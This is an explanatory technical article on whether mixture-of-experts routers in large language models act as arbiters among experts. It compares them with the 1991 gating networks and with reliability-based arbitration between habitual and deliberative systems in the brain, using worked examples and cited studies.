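# Mixture-of-experts routers and whether they arbitrate between parts of a neural network

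## How a mixture-of-experts layer chooses among its experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many small networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. A learned component called the router (also known as the gate or gating network) selects which ones run. The idea dates from 1991, and by 2026 it had become the standard way to build large language models, which write text by predicting it one piece at a time.

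An arbiter weighs competing candidates against each other and keeps any one of them from taking over. A mixture-of-experts router picks among experts, but whether it is an arbiter in this sense depends on what the layer computes.

### Tokens, hidden states and the running sum

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training starts them at random values, runs the network on an example, and computes a loss, a number that is high when the output is bad. For a language model, the loss is high when the network gave a low probability to the piece of text that came next. Calculus then gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and together these directions make up the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a tiny step in its direction and goes on to the next example.

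Those pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network represents each token as a list of numbers called its hidden state. The list has 8,192 entries in Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a model that Qwen, the language-model group of the Chinese company Alibaba, released in August 2026.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which means stacks of layers with two parts each. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the hidden state for "apple" can come to reflect whether the text is about fruit or about software. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. Neither part overwrites the hidden state. Each computes a correction and adds it on, so the hidden state is a running sum (the residual stream) of everything the layers so far have contributed. With $h$ for the hidden state that reaches the feed-forward part, and leaving out a rescaling step,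 the update is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \mathrm{FFN}(h).$$

Some recent designs vary this. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, each layer draws selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up uniformly (Kimi, 2026). Plain addition is still the usual case, and it bears on the question of arbitration because each expert's output is one term in a sum that later layers work from, and does not shut out the other experts' outputs.

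### From scores to a weighted sum

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with $N$ of them, $E_1$ to $E_N$, and puts a router in front. The usual router is one matrix $W$ with a row $w_i$ for each expert. Multiplying it by the hidden state gives one router score per expert:

$$s = Wh, \qquad s_i = w_i \cdot h.$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The score is high when the hidden state points in the direction of row $w_i$.

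Next comes the cut. The layer keeps the set $\mathcal{K}$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores (top-k routing) and ignores the rest. It turns the surviving scores into gate weights, which are positive and add up to 1, by a function called the softmax. In the form that Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, gives for it:

$$g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{K}} e^{s_j}} \quad \text{for } i \in \mathcal{K}.$$

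Only now do any experts run. The layer multiplies each selected expert's output by its gate weight and adds the lot to the running sum:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i \, E_i(h).$$

As a small example, suppose the hidden state is $h = (1, 2)$ and the router matrix has rows $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$, one for each of four experts. The experts' scores are then 2, 1, 0 and -1. With $k = 2$, only experts 1 and 2 run. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, their gate weights are $7.39 / 10.11 \approx 0.73$ and $2.72 / 10.11 \approx 0.27$. If expert 1 outputs $(0.5, 0)$ and expert 2 outputs $(-1, 1)$, the weighted sum is about $(0.10, 0.27)$, and adding it to $h$ gives a new hidden state of about $(1.10, 2.27)$. The two experts' contributions to the first entry have opposite signs and mostly cancel, because the layer blends their outputs instead of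 choosing one.

Expert 3 could have scored 0.99 instead of 0 without changing the result, because the layer ignores every score below the cutoff. Lowering all four scores by 10 would also have changed nothing, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. So 0.73 is a share relative to expert 2, and it doesn't measure how well either expert handles this token. The shares add up to 1 even on a token that every expert handles badly.

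Models differ in how they turn scores into gate weights. In the training runs in *ExpertMuon-Compass* (2026), the router takes the softmax over all the experts, keeps two, and rescales those two to add up to 1. Ignoring a correction for uneven use, this gives the same 0.73 and 0.27. Without the rescaling, the weights would be 0.64 and 0.24, and the layer's contribution would shrink a little. Another common choice is to use a sigmoid function to map each score separately to a value between 0 and 1, and then normalize. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) lists this option alongside the softmax. On the same scores, it gives roughly 0.55 and 0.45. The same ranking can therefore produce a lopsided blend or a nearly even one, depending on a formula that the designers fixed in advance.

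### What the router has to go on

The router scores the experts and eliminates most of them before any expert produces an output, so it cannot compare their outputs. *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest router as using only the token's hidden state at that layer. It also mentions routers that use information about the whole sequence or document, or the output of a separate classifier, but this is still information about the input.

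An expert's score is only loosely connected to what the expert contains, because the formula for $s_i$ does not refer to the contents of $E_i$. If an engineer took the finished layer from the example and swapped the contents of experts 1 and 3, leaving the router matrix alone, the scores would stay at 2, 1, 0 and -1. The token would still go to slot 1 with a gate weight of 0.73, but a different network would process it.

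What connects the two is training. During training the selected experts do run, their outputs affect the loss, and the gate weights multiply those outputs. If a bit more of expert 1 and a bit less of expert 2 would have lowered the loss on some token, gradient descent adjusts the router in that direction. So the matrix can accumulate a record of which expert helped on which kind of hidden state, and at run time the router applies that record to a new token. (How accurate the record is turns out to be a separate and harder question.)

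Li points out that an expert gets no gradient from a token it wasn't selected for. Training on our example token would therefore give the layer information about experts 1 and 2, but not about whether expert 3 or 4 would have done better. Experts that rarely run rarely improve, which is one reason training can end up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts (routing collapse), and why designers add some form of load balancing to encourage equal use.

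When $k = 1$, the formula above gives the selected expert a gate weight of exactly 1 whatever its score, so the weight provides no training signal for comparing experts. Single-expert designs usually avoid this by taking the softmax over all the experts and not rescaling. Even so, Li and colleagues found that models with one active expert performed below the trend of their other models for the same amount of compute. They tentatively suggest that this is because each token updates only one row of the router matrix, so the rows cannot be calibrated against each other. If they are right, the router learns to compare experts only when two or more of them run on the same token.

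### How common the design is, and how large

Li and colleagues call mixture-of-experts architectures standard in large language models, and recent releases support this. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes a closed model that is a sparse mixture-of-experts transformer, meaning that it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) records new mixture-of-experts models from Xiaomi, Fireworks, StepFun, NaiveAI, Aleph Alpha and Meta in less than four weeks up to mid-October 2026. These models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters.

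Mixture-of-experts models are attractive because they can store a great many parameters but use only a small part of them for each token, which saves computation. Google's Gemma 4 family includes a mixture-of-experts version and a dense version, which runs all of its 31 billion parameters on every token. Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes* reports that the mixture-of-experts version uses about 3.8 billion of its 25.2 billion parameters per token, roughly an eighth as many as the dense version. It scores slightly lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, with 82.6 compared to the dense version's 85.2.

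Typical sizes have moved a long way in under three years:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8×7B (2024) | 8 | 2 | none | 46.7 billion / 12.9 billion | Li |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (2025) | 128 | 8 | none | 30.5 billion / 3.3 billion | Qwen |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B (2026) | 128 | 8 | 1 | 25.2 billion / 3.8 billion | Raschka |
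| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (2026) | 512 | 10 | 1 | 2.4 trillion / 95 billion | Qwen |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Kimi |

Mixtral's router passes over three quarters of its experts for any token. Kimi K3's passes over more than 98% of them.

The router is much smaller than the experts it selects among. A plain router matrix in Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B would need 512 rows of 8,192 numbers, about 4.2 million in all, which is less than a tenth of the roughly 50 million in a single expert. Any judgment involved in the selection has to fit into one multiplication by that matrix.

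Li and colleagues ran over 2,000 training runs, on models of up to 6.6 billion parameters, and found that quality kept improving as they added experts while holding the active parameters fixed. They also split an ordinary feed-forward network into as many as eight pieces, kept all the pieces active, and in some runs had a learned router-like component weight them. Quality got worse at every size they tested. In these experiments, learned weighting brought no gain by itself, and the advantage of mixture-of-experts models came mainly from the extra parameters. The experiments don't settle whether it matters which of those extra parameters a given token reaches.

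### Dozens of routers, and experts that bypass them

A mixture-of-experts model has many routers. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each of the 48 layers has its own 128 experts and a router that chooses 8 of them, as *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) describes. A single token passes through 48 routers and activates 384 of the model's 6,144 experts. Each layer has about 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight. No component oversees the 48 choices. They affect each other only through the hidden state, which the experts in one layer change before the next layer's router uses it to compute its scores.

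The experts chosen for a word also depend on its context. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a text about programming, and recorded which experts ran in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The two selections largely overlapped in the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers, after attention had mixed in more of the surrounding text. To be testable, a claim such as "this expert handles fruit" would therefore need to specify at least the layer and something about the context.

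Many models also contain experts that no router selects. A shared expert runs on every token, and in the simplest version the layer just adds its output to the sum:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \sum_j E^{\text{shared}}_j(h) + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}} g_i \, E_i(h).$$

The reason for using a shared expert, which Li traces to the DeepSeekMoE architecture, is that all tokens need some of the same knowledge. Without a shared expert, each routed expert has to learn its own copy of that knowledge. A shared expert can hold it instead, so that the routed experts can learn different things.

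The evidence that shared experts help is mixed. Li and colleagues found that adding one left quality about the same or made it worse in every configuration they tried. They held the number of active parameters fixed, so adding a shared expert left fewer for the routed experts. Qwen3 dropped shared experts, but Qwen put one back in Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and kept it in Qwen3.8. The benefit may appear only at sizes far above 6.6 billion parameters, or it may have little to do with knowledge. Large models spread their experts over many chips, and Li notes that the shared expert can run while tokens are still travelling between chips, which saves time whether or not it improves the predictions.

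The shared expert complicates the idea that a router arbitrates among experts, because it contributes to every token in its layer without competing for selection. Any limits the router places on the experts it selects do not apply to the shared expert.

### Four questions that define arbitration

Arbitration here means choosing or weighting competing candidates by comparing their merits for the case at hand. People also expect an arbiter to stop any one party from dominating. Researchers can check a neural network for arbitration by asking four questions. These questions are this reference's own test, not an established standard in the field.

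1. Do the candidates offer different things? If all four experts in the worked example computed the same function, every possible selection would produce the same sum, and there would be nothing to arbitrate.
2. Does the choice reflect what the candidates can do? A researcher can force experts 3 and 4 to run on the example token and check whether they would have lowered the loss more than experts 1 and 2 did. The router need not compare outputs at run time to do well here. A good enough record from training would serve.
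3. Does the choice change the outcome? Experts can differ while the choice among them hardly matters, because each supplies only one term of a long sum and later layers may make up for a poor one. The natural check is to override the router with some other selection and measure how much worse the model predicts.
4. Does anything keep one candidate from dominating? This can mean two things. An expert's load is the fraction of tokens it receives. Its influence is how much the model's output would change if someone removed or replaced what it contributes. An expert with a modest load can still have great influence on the tokens it does receive.

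A router can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. One that assigned tokens to experts at random would do well on the last question, because it would spread the load evenly, but it would fail the one about what the experts can do. The reverse would be true of a router that always sent every token to the best expert. All four answers are also matters of degree, and in a model with 48 or 92 routers, they may differ between early and late layers.

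## The view that the router is a learned arbiter

On this view, the experts are compared during training, and the router's weights store the result for use at run time. Accounts of current language models often assume something like this. *Large language model developments*, for example, describes the gating network as "selecting the best expert for each input". This is a strong claim about a component that runs before any expert has produced an output, but it comes close to describing the system in which the idea began.

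### Experts that compete for training cases

*Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991) addresses a problem called interference. When a single network learns several different subtasks, weight changes that help with one tend to hurt performance on the others, which slows learning. Jacobs and colleagues instead trained several small expert networks together with a gating network, which takes the input and outputs the probability of using each expert.

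This only helps if different experts end up with different cases, and that depends on the loss. Write $d$ for the desired output, $o_i$ for the output of expert $i$, and $p_i$ for its gate weight. Earlier systems had blended the experts' outputs and measured the error of the blend:

$$E_{\text{blend}} = \Big\| d - \sum_i p_i \, o_i \Big\|^2.$$

Suppose the desired output is 1, and two experts with gate weights of 0.5 output 3 and -1. The blend is exactly 1 and the loss is zero, so nothing pushes either expert to change, although each of them is off by 2. Each is useful only as a correction to the other, and if one of them shifts, the other has to shift to make up for it. Jacobs and colleagues objected that this coupling tends to produce solutions that use many experts on every case. (Hampshire and Waibel, who had used the blended loss in 1989, avoided the trouble by training each expert separately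 on a subtask chosen in advance.)

The 1991 alternative treats the gate weights as real odds. Imagine that the system draws one expert at random, with probability $p_i$, and that this expert has to supply the whole answer. Imagine also that the answer is a little noisy, so that it falls somewhere on a bell curve centred on $o_i$. The probability of hitting the desired output is then proportional to $e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2}$, which is 1 for a perfect expert and shrinks quickly as the error grows. Averaging this over the experts and taking the negative logarithm gives the loss:

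$$E = -\log \sum_i p_i \, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2}.$$

For the two experts at 3 and -1, the loss is now 2 instead of 0 because their errors no longer cancel out, and the gradient pulls both towards 1.

### How the gate learns from the comparison

Write $f_i = e^{-\frac{1}{2}\|d - o_i\|^2}$ for how well expert $i$ fits the case, and $L = \sum_j p_j f_j$, so that $E = -\log L$. The gate weights come from the router scores $s_i$ through a softmax over all the experts. Raising one score therefore raises that expert's weight and lowers all the others:

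$$\frac{\partial p_j}{\partial s_i} = p_j(\delta_{ij} - p_i),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same expert and 0 otherwise. Training lowers $E$, which means raising $\log L$, and the direction for each score is

$$\frac{\partial \log L}{\partial s_i} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_j f_j \, p_j(\delta_{ij} - p_i) = \frac{p_i f_i}{L} - p_i = r_i - p_i.$$

Jacobs and Jordan (1991) derive this result in *A competitive modular connectionist architecture*. The quantity $r_i = p_i f_i / \sum_j p_j f_j$ is expert $i$'s responsibility for the case. The prior, $p_i$, is the probability assigned to expert $i$ before the right answer is seen, and the responsibility is the posterior, the probability afterwards. Each expert's score moves in proportion to the difference between its posterior and its prior. The priors and the posteriors each sum to 1, so when one expert's score is pushed up, the other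 scores together are pushed down by the same amount.

Take two experts that start level, with squared errors of 1 and 4 on some case, and suppose for simplicity that training adjusts the two scores directly with a step size of 1:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gate weight before | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Squared error | 1 | 4 |
| Fit, $f_i$ | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Responsibility, $r_i$ | 0.82 | 0.18 |
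| Change in score | +0.32 | -0.32 |
| Gate weight after | 0.65 | 0.35 |

The responsibilities also control how fast the experts learn. Each expert's output moves towards the desired output in proportion to its responsibility times its distance from the target. This is $0.82 \times 1 = 0.82$ for expert 1 and $0.18 \times 2 = 0.36$ for expert 2, so expert 1, which was already closer, learns more than twice as fast. Jacobs and colleagues had also tried a simpler loss, the average of the experts' squared errors weighted by $p_i$, which worked, but less well. In this example, it would make expert 2 move twice as fast as expert 1, so the gap between them would shrink and they would stay alike for longer.

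If the same case appears again with the same errors, expert 1's responsibility rises to 0.89. When the errors are unequal, the process stops only once one expert has all the weight. Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, report that training ends roughly at this point, with the gate nearly always giving one expert a weight close to 1 on each case.

The 1991 training procedure is about as close to arbitration as a mixture of experts gets. Every expert produces an answer, and the procedure evaluates each answer separately and adjusts the gate's scores accordingly. But the evaluations depend on the desired output $d$, which is available only during training. Afterwards the gate uses only the input, as a modern router does.

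### What the early systems learned to do

Jacobs and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 75 speakers saying four vowels. They represented each recording by the first two resonant frequencies of the speaker's vocal tract. Each expert could only draw one straight line through the plane defined by these two frequencies. After training on 50 speakers, mixtures of experts and ordinary networks of about the same size all correctly classified 90% of the vowels from the other 25. Mixtures with 4 and 8 experts needed on average 1,124 and 1,083 passes through the training data, compared to 2,209 and 2,435 for ordinary networks with 6 and 12 hidden units. So on this task competition roughly halved the training time without improving accuracy.

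At first, the gate gave every expert the same weight, and all the experts moved towards the same compromise line. Small differences between them then grew. In the run that Jacobs and colleagues traced, one expert came to handle one pair of easily confused vowels, and two others shared the second pair, whose boundary is slightly curved. In every run, all but two or three experts ended with gate weights of effectively zero, even when the mixture had started with eight.

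Jacobs and colleagues present this as efficient, and in a small system it may well be. But nothing in the 1991 loss prevents the router from sending most inputs to one expert, and the loss favors whichever expert already performs best.

Nowlan and Hinton made the task harder by using ten vowels, and the mixtures were again more accurate. On speakers they had not trained on, the error rate was 15.1% for the mixture and 23.3% for a single network. When the systems also had information about the speaker's range of frequencies and whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, the error rates fell to 6.2% and 16.1%, which widened the gap. Some of that gap could be due to training in stages, which is easy with a mixture and hard with a single network.

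In another of their runs, the gate received only the speaker's identity while the experts received only the sounds. One expert ended up with 84% of the men and another with 87% of the children, although nobody had given the system those categories. This supports the arbiter view because, without access to the sounds, the gate could only have learned the grouping from how well different experts did on different speakers.

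The best early evidence that a gate can match a task to a suitable expert comes from Jacobs and Jordan. They trained a network to identify either which of nine objects was present or which of nine places it was in. A network with no hidden units can learn the "where" task, but the "what" task requires some. The network had three experts, with 36, 18 and no hidden units, and the gate's only input was a signal indicating the task. In every simulation, one of the larger experts learned the "what" task and the expert without hidden units learned the "where" task. The gate had no information about the experts' internal structure, so competition for the training cases was enough to produce the match.

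They also trained six experts to control a simulated robot arm carrying different loads. The gate received a label for each load but not its mass. Training still allocated different experts to light, medium and heavy loads, and the system learned faster than a single network.

### Training by expectation-maximization

Jordan and Jacobs later trained these models by expectation-maximization, a general statistical method for fitting a model when part of the data is missing. The missing part here is which expert each case belongs to. The method alternates between two steps:

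1. Hold all the weights fixed, and compute every expert's responsibility for every training case.
2. Hold the responsibilities fixed, and refit the networks. Each expert trains on all the cases, but a case counts only in proportion to that expert's responsibility for it. The gate trains to predict the responsibilities from the input.

In the example with squared errors of 1 and 4, expert 1 would train on the case at 82% of full strength and expert 2 at 18%. The gate's training target for that input would be (0.82, 0.18).

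Jordan and Jacobs also arranged the experts in a tree, which they called a hierarchical mixture of experts. A gate at the top divides the weight among branches, and a gate in each branch divides that branch's weight among its experts. If the top gate gives a branch 0.7 and the lower gate gives an expert 0.6 of that, the expert's overall weight is 0.42. *A markov classification model for metabolic pathways* applies a two-level version to biology. Its top level groups sequences by the dominant pathway they resemble, and the resulting probabilities set how much each sequence counts in training each classifier below.

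The arbiter view is quite literal when the model is trained by expectation-maximization. The gate learns to predict how responsible each expert will be for a case from data on how responsible each expert was for past cases.

### Arbitration between two systems in the brain

Neuroscientists use the word arbitration for how the brain divides control between two ways of learning. The habitual (model-free) system learns from experience which actions have paid off. The deliberative (model-based) system learns how the world works and plans ahead. Ding's Caltech thesis illustrates the difference with two rats that both know the way to some cheese. If someone feeds them cheese until they are full, the deliberative rat loses interest at once, while the habitual rat keeps running the route until it finds that the cheese is no longer worth having.

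The two systems make different kinds of prediction errors. The habitual system's reward prediction error is the difference between the reward it predicted and the reward received. The deliberative system predicts which state an action will lead to, and Ding defines its state prediction error as 1 minus the probability it had assigned to the state that followed.

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) looked for the part of the brain that settles which system is in control. According to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, volunteers in a brain scanner played a game, turning left or right twice to reach a room with coins. The researchers varied which colours of coin were worth money and how reliably a move led to the intended room. They compared several computational models with the players' choices and brain scans. The best-fitting model had an arbitrator that tracked how far each system's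 predictions had been off and gave more control to the more reliable one. Activity in two prefrontal regions, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, varied with these reliability estimates.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, set out the equation behind this model. With $P$ for the probability that the deliberative system is in control,

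$$\frac{dP}{dt} = \alpha(1 - P) - \beta P, \qquad \alpha = \frac{A}{1 + e^{Bx}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the rate at which control passes from habit to deliberation, and $x$ is the reliability of the habitual system, which is high when its recent reward prediction errors have been small. The constant $A$ sets the maximum rate and $B$ the steepness. The more reliable the habitual system has been, the more slowly it loses control. The opposite rate $\beta$ depends in the same way on the reliability of the deliberative system. If both reliabilities stay constant, $P$ settles at $\alpha / (\alpha + \beta)$. For example, if $A = 1$ and $B = 2$ for both rates, and the reliabilities are 0.2 for habit and 0.8 for deliberation, then $\alpha \approx 0.40$, $\beta \approx 0.17$, and deliberation ends up with about 70% of the control.

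The equation can also be written as

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = (\alpha + \beta)\left(\frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta} - P\right),$$

which has the same shape as the 1991 rule. In both, the push is a target minus the current share, and the target favours the candidate with the smaller errors. The difference lies in which errors count. The brain model uses a running record of each system's recent errors, whatever the present case happens to be. The 1991 rule uses the errors on a single case, and the gate learns to associate the result with that kind of input.

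### How well the brain findings hold up

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 adults, 22 of them in a scanner, and again found reliability signals for both systems in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex. Activity there most closely followed the reliability of whichever system was doing better at the time. They also varied how many options the players had. They had expected harder problems to push people towards habit, but in the best-fitting of 117 versions of the model, harder problems pushed people towards deliberation. When the outcomes of moves were also highly unpredictable, though, people fell back on habit. So reliability isn't the only factor. *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* goes further and proposes that people compare each system's costs and benefits for the task, which would still be arbitration, but based on something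 other than reliability alone.

In *Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts*, O'Doherty and colleagues (2021) generalize this into a theory whose name comes from machine learning. They propose that the brain is a mixture of many expert systems, which it weights by their relative reliability, with some preference for simpler ones. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* offers some support. It reports signals for arbitration between learning from other people and learning from one's own experience, in a region that overlaps with the one Lee and colleagues found.

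Brain scans can show that activity in a region correlates with reliability, but researchers have to interfere with the region to find out whether it causes the shift in control. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in volunteers, and their behaviour became more habitual (*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*). But Kim and colleagues found state prediction errors in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, so the disruption may have weakened the deliberative system rather than the arbiter.

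Woo, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty*, come closer to separating the two. Their monkeys chose between two pictures, one on each side of a screen. Depending on the block of trials, either one picture or one side was rewarded more often. The monkeys had to work out which rule applied, and partway through each block the better and worse options swapped. The study compared intact monkeys with four that had amygdala lesions and three with lesions of the ventral striatum, a region involved in learning the value of objects.

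They fitted a model in which a weight shifts between picture-based and side-based learning. In intact monkeys, late in a block, the weight moved faster towards the system that suited the block than away from it. After amygdala lesions, the two rates no longer differed significantly. These monkeys also did worse than intact ones when only the side mattered, which poor learning about pictures would not explain. Lesions of the ventral striatum weakened learning about pictures but left the arbitration relatively intact. The groups are small, and the rates were inferred from a model, not measured directly, but this is better evidence for a separable arbitration process than scans alone can provide.

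Woo and colleagues also complicate the idea that the arbiter tracks the size of prediction errors. Of the four possible reliability signals they tested, the value each system had assigned to the chosen option fitted the choices best. When the better option pays off only 60% or 80% of the time, a system that has correctly learned to expect a reward will often not get one. This produces a large error, so an arbiter that used error size would rely less on the right system. The value estimate is less affected by a single missed reward.

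### What is fixed and what is learned

Anatomy seems to fix roughly where the brain's arbiter is and which systems it chooses between. Experience sets how much control each system has, which can change within a few trials. In a mixture-of-experts language model, the designers fix the number of experts, the number $k$ that run, and the formula that turns scores into gate weights. Training sets the router matrix and the experts' parameters, which don't change in ordinary use.

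| | Brain (reliability account) | 1991 gating network | Top-k router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed beforehand | Rough location of the systems and the arbiter | Number of experts, softmax | Number of experts, $k$, gate-weight formula |
| Learned | Each system's predictions and reliability | Gate and experts | Router matrix and experts |
| Candidates with an error of their own | Both systems | Every expert, in training | None |
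| What shifts the weights in use | Recent outcomes | The input | The hidden state |

The evidence for separate habitual and deliberative systems is less clear than the brain column suggests. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) expected the ventral striatum to carry a purely habitual error signal. They found a mixture of habitual and deliberative predictions, in about the proportions that best explained people's choices. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* reports something similar in the caudate, another part of the striatum, where neurons carry deliberative estimates of value along with signs of a habitual error. If the two systems overlap this much, "arbitration between systems" may partly describe the models researchers fit to the data rather than the brain itself.

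The division of labour may not be fixed either. *Anatomical and functional plasticity in early blind individuals* applies the 1991 architecture to the brains of people blind from an early age, treating brain modules as experts that compete for tasks.

Fixing $k$ in advance also prevents the router from choosing how many experts to use for each token. If $k$ is 8, eight experts run on every token, even if one would have been enough or twenty would have helped. The router can give a selected expert a small gate weight, but it can't add a ninth expert.

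### Where a modern router departs from both models

If someone corrupted the weights of one of a language model's experts after training and it began to fail, the router would go on scoring that expert as before, because it doesn't track how well each expert performs. An arbiter like the brain's would detect the errors and shift control to other experts.

Defenders can reply that the 1991 gate also has no such record after training, yet its inventors still described it as mediating a competition. A record matters most when the candidates' reliability keeps changing, and the experts in a finished model don't change in ordinary use. Kim and colleagues point out that their arbitration model settles into a fixed mixture in a stable environment. Router scores also differ from one token to the next, which is closer to judging the case at hand than the brain model's record of recent trials in general.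 I find this reply persuasive for text that resembles the training data. On unfamiliar text, though, the experts' relative merits may differ from those in training, and nothing would correct the router at run time.

This view is harder to defend when it comes to how modern layers combine their experts. A mixture-of-experts layer adds the selected experts' outputs together before the loss is computed, which is the cooperative arrangement that Jacobs and colleagues argued against. Two experts can both be far off and have their errors cancel, as in the example with 3 and -1, and training will leave them as they are. A layer in the middle of a language model has no desired output $d$ of its own, because the only target is the next token, many layers later. Without $d$, each expert has no separate error, and so no responsibility in the 1991 sense. Experts that the router doesn't select also produce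 no output to compare, whereas the 1991 procedure scored every expert on every case.

A system can blend its candidates' outputs and still arbitrate between them. Jacobs and Jordan's system also outputs a weighted sum, and the 1991 vowel test scored a weighted average of the experts' answers. The brain seems to blend too, since Kim and colleagues found a signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex for the combined value of the habitual and deliberative predictions. But in all of these cases each candidate learns from its own error, whereas the experts in a modern layer learn only from the whole network's error.

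Cooperation among experts may also work better for predicting text. Li and colleagues found that models with a single active expert performed below the trend of their other models, which suggests that it does. If so, the modern design is sensible, but its router is less like an arbiter.

Defenders mainly reply that the experts still compete even as they cooperate, because the selected experts usually divide a fixed total of gate weight and training keeps adjusting their shares. Over enough tokens, the router matrix could come to encode a comparison much like the one that expectation-maximization makes explicitly. The "what" and "where" experiment shows that a gate can learn to match inputs to experts well this way without access to the experts' contents.

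That experiment, however, scored each expert separately. A modern router learns from how much an expert helped when added to the others that ran with it, so an expert could score well mainly because it makes up for a partner's mistakes.

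## The view that the router only sorts inputs

According to the sorting view, an expert handles certain tokens well because it has received such tokens throughout training, whereas the arbiter view treats the expert's skill as the reason it receives them. On the sorting view, the router only has to keep sending similar tokens to the same expert, and gradient descent fits each expert to the tokens it gets. If this is right, the router doesn't need to store anything about how well each expert handles different tokens.

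### Similar hidden states get similar scores

Wang and colleagues base their case on the form of the router. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, and a matrix can stretch the difference between two hidden states only so far. In its simplest form, the limit is

$$\|Wh - Wh'\| \le \|W\| \, \|h - h'\|.$$

The left side is the distance between the two tokens' lists of router scores, $\|h - h'\|$ is the distance between their hidden states, and $\|W\|$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any difference.

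The earlier router matrix, with rows $(0, 1)$, $(1, 0)$, $(2, -1)$ and $(1, -1)$, gives a token at $(1, 2)$ the scores 2, 1, 0 and -1. A second token at $(1.1, 1.9)$ gets 1.9, 1.1, 0.3 and -0.8. Experts 1 and 2 have the two highest scores in both cases, so they run for both tokens. The two hidden states are about 0.14 apart, and this matrix stretches differences by a factor of at most 2.80, so the scores can be at most 0.40 apart, and they are 0.39 apart.

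Wang and colleagues' first proposition tightens this limit. A router could be very sensitive to a direction in which hidden states from real text hardly ever differ, and counting that direction would make the limit too loose to be useful. Wang and colleagues therefore measure the stretch only along the directions in which real hidden states vary most, and add a term, usually small, to cover the rest.

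The limit does not work in reverse, because tokens with very different hidden states can get the same experts. A token at $(2, 5)$ is more than 20 times as far from $(1, 2)$ as the second token was, but its scores are 5, 2, -1 and -3, so it also gets experts 1 and 2. Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that similar hidden states are both necessary and sufficient to explain similar expert use, but the body of the paper supports only "sufficient". Even that needs a qualification, because the proposition limits how much the scores differ, while the layer chooses experts by ranking the scores. Tokens at $(0.99, 1.01)$ and $(1.01, 0.99)$ are closer together than any pair so far, yet the first gets experts 1 and 2 and the second gets experts 2 and 3, because the scores are nearly tied and a small change reorders them.

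Tests on five pretrained models fit this picture. Wang and colleagues compared every pair of tokens within a sample of 16 web texts, at the middle layer of each model. In all five models, tokens with similar hidden states had similar scores, and tokens with dissimilar hidden states sometimes did too. They found much the same pattern when they compared whole texts, using 100 web texts and 100 mathematical ones. Texts from different collections tended to have less similar hidden states than texts from the same one, which would be enough to produce apparent "maths experts" even if the router didn't recognise mathematics. They suggest that hidden states from all domains also have something in common, which could explain reports that a small group of experts handles most tokens in every domain.

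### What the router sorts by

The router often groups inputs differently from how a person would. Wang and colleagues ran solutions to 30 competition mathematics questions, written by 60 reasoning models, through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they recorded the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the expert use. When two different models had answered the same question, these sets overlapped by only about 60%. The sets overlapped about as much when one model had answered two different questions, and far more when one model had answered the same question repeatedly. The model that wrote a solution therefore affected the sorting about as much as the question did.

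Unrelated texts can also activate nearly the same experts. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test for AI systems, activated almost exactly the same experts as a Wikipedia passage about Wimbledon. Wang and colleagues then removed 20 of the 32 experts in each of the last two layers, keeping the 12 that a single handwritten paragraph had used most. The loss on prompts rose by less than 10%.

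This held only while the model was processing the prompt. Once it began to write its answer, the two selections diverged, and the removed experts mattered a good deal. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the fixed format in which gpt-oss-20b begins every response, which would make the final hidden states of very different prompts similar. They found no comparable effect in ERNIE-4.5-21B, which does not produce this kind of structured reasoning output.

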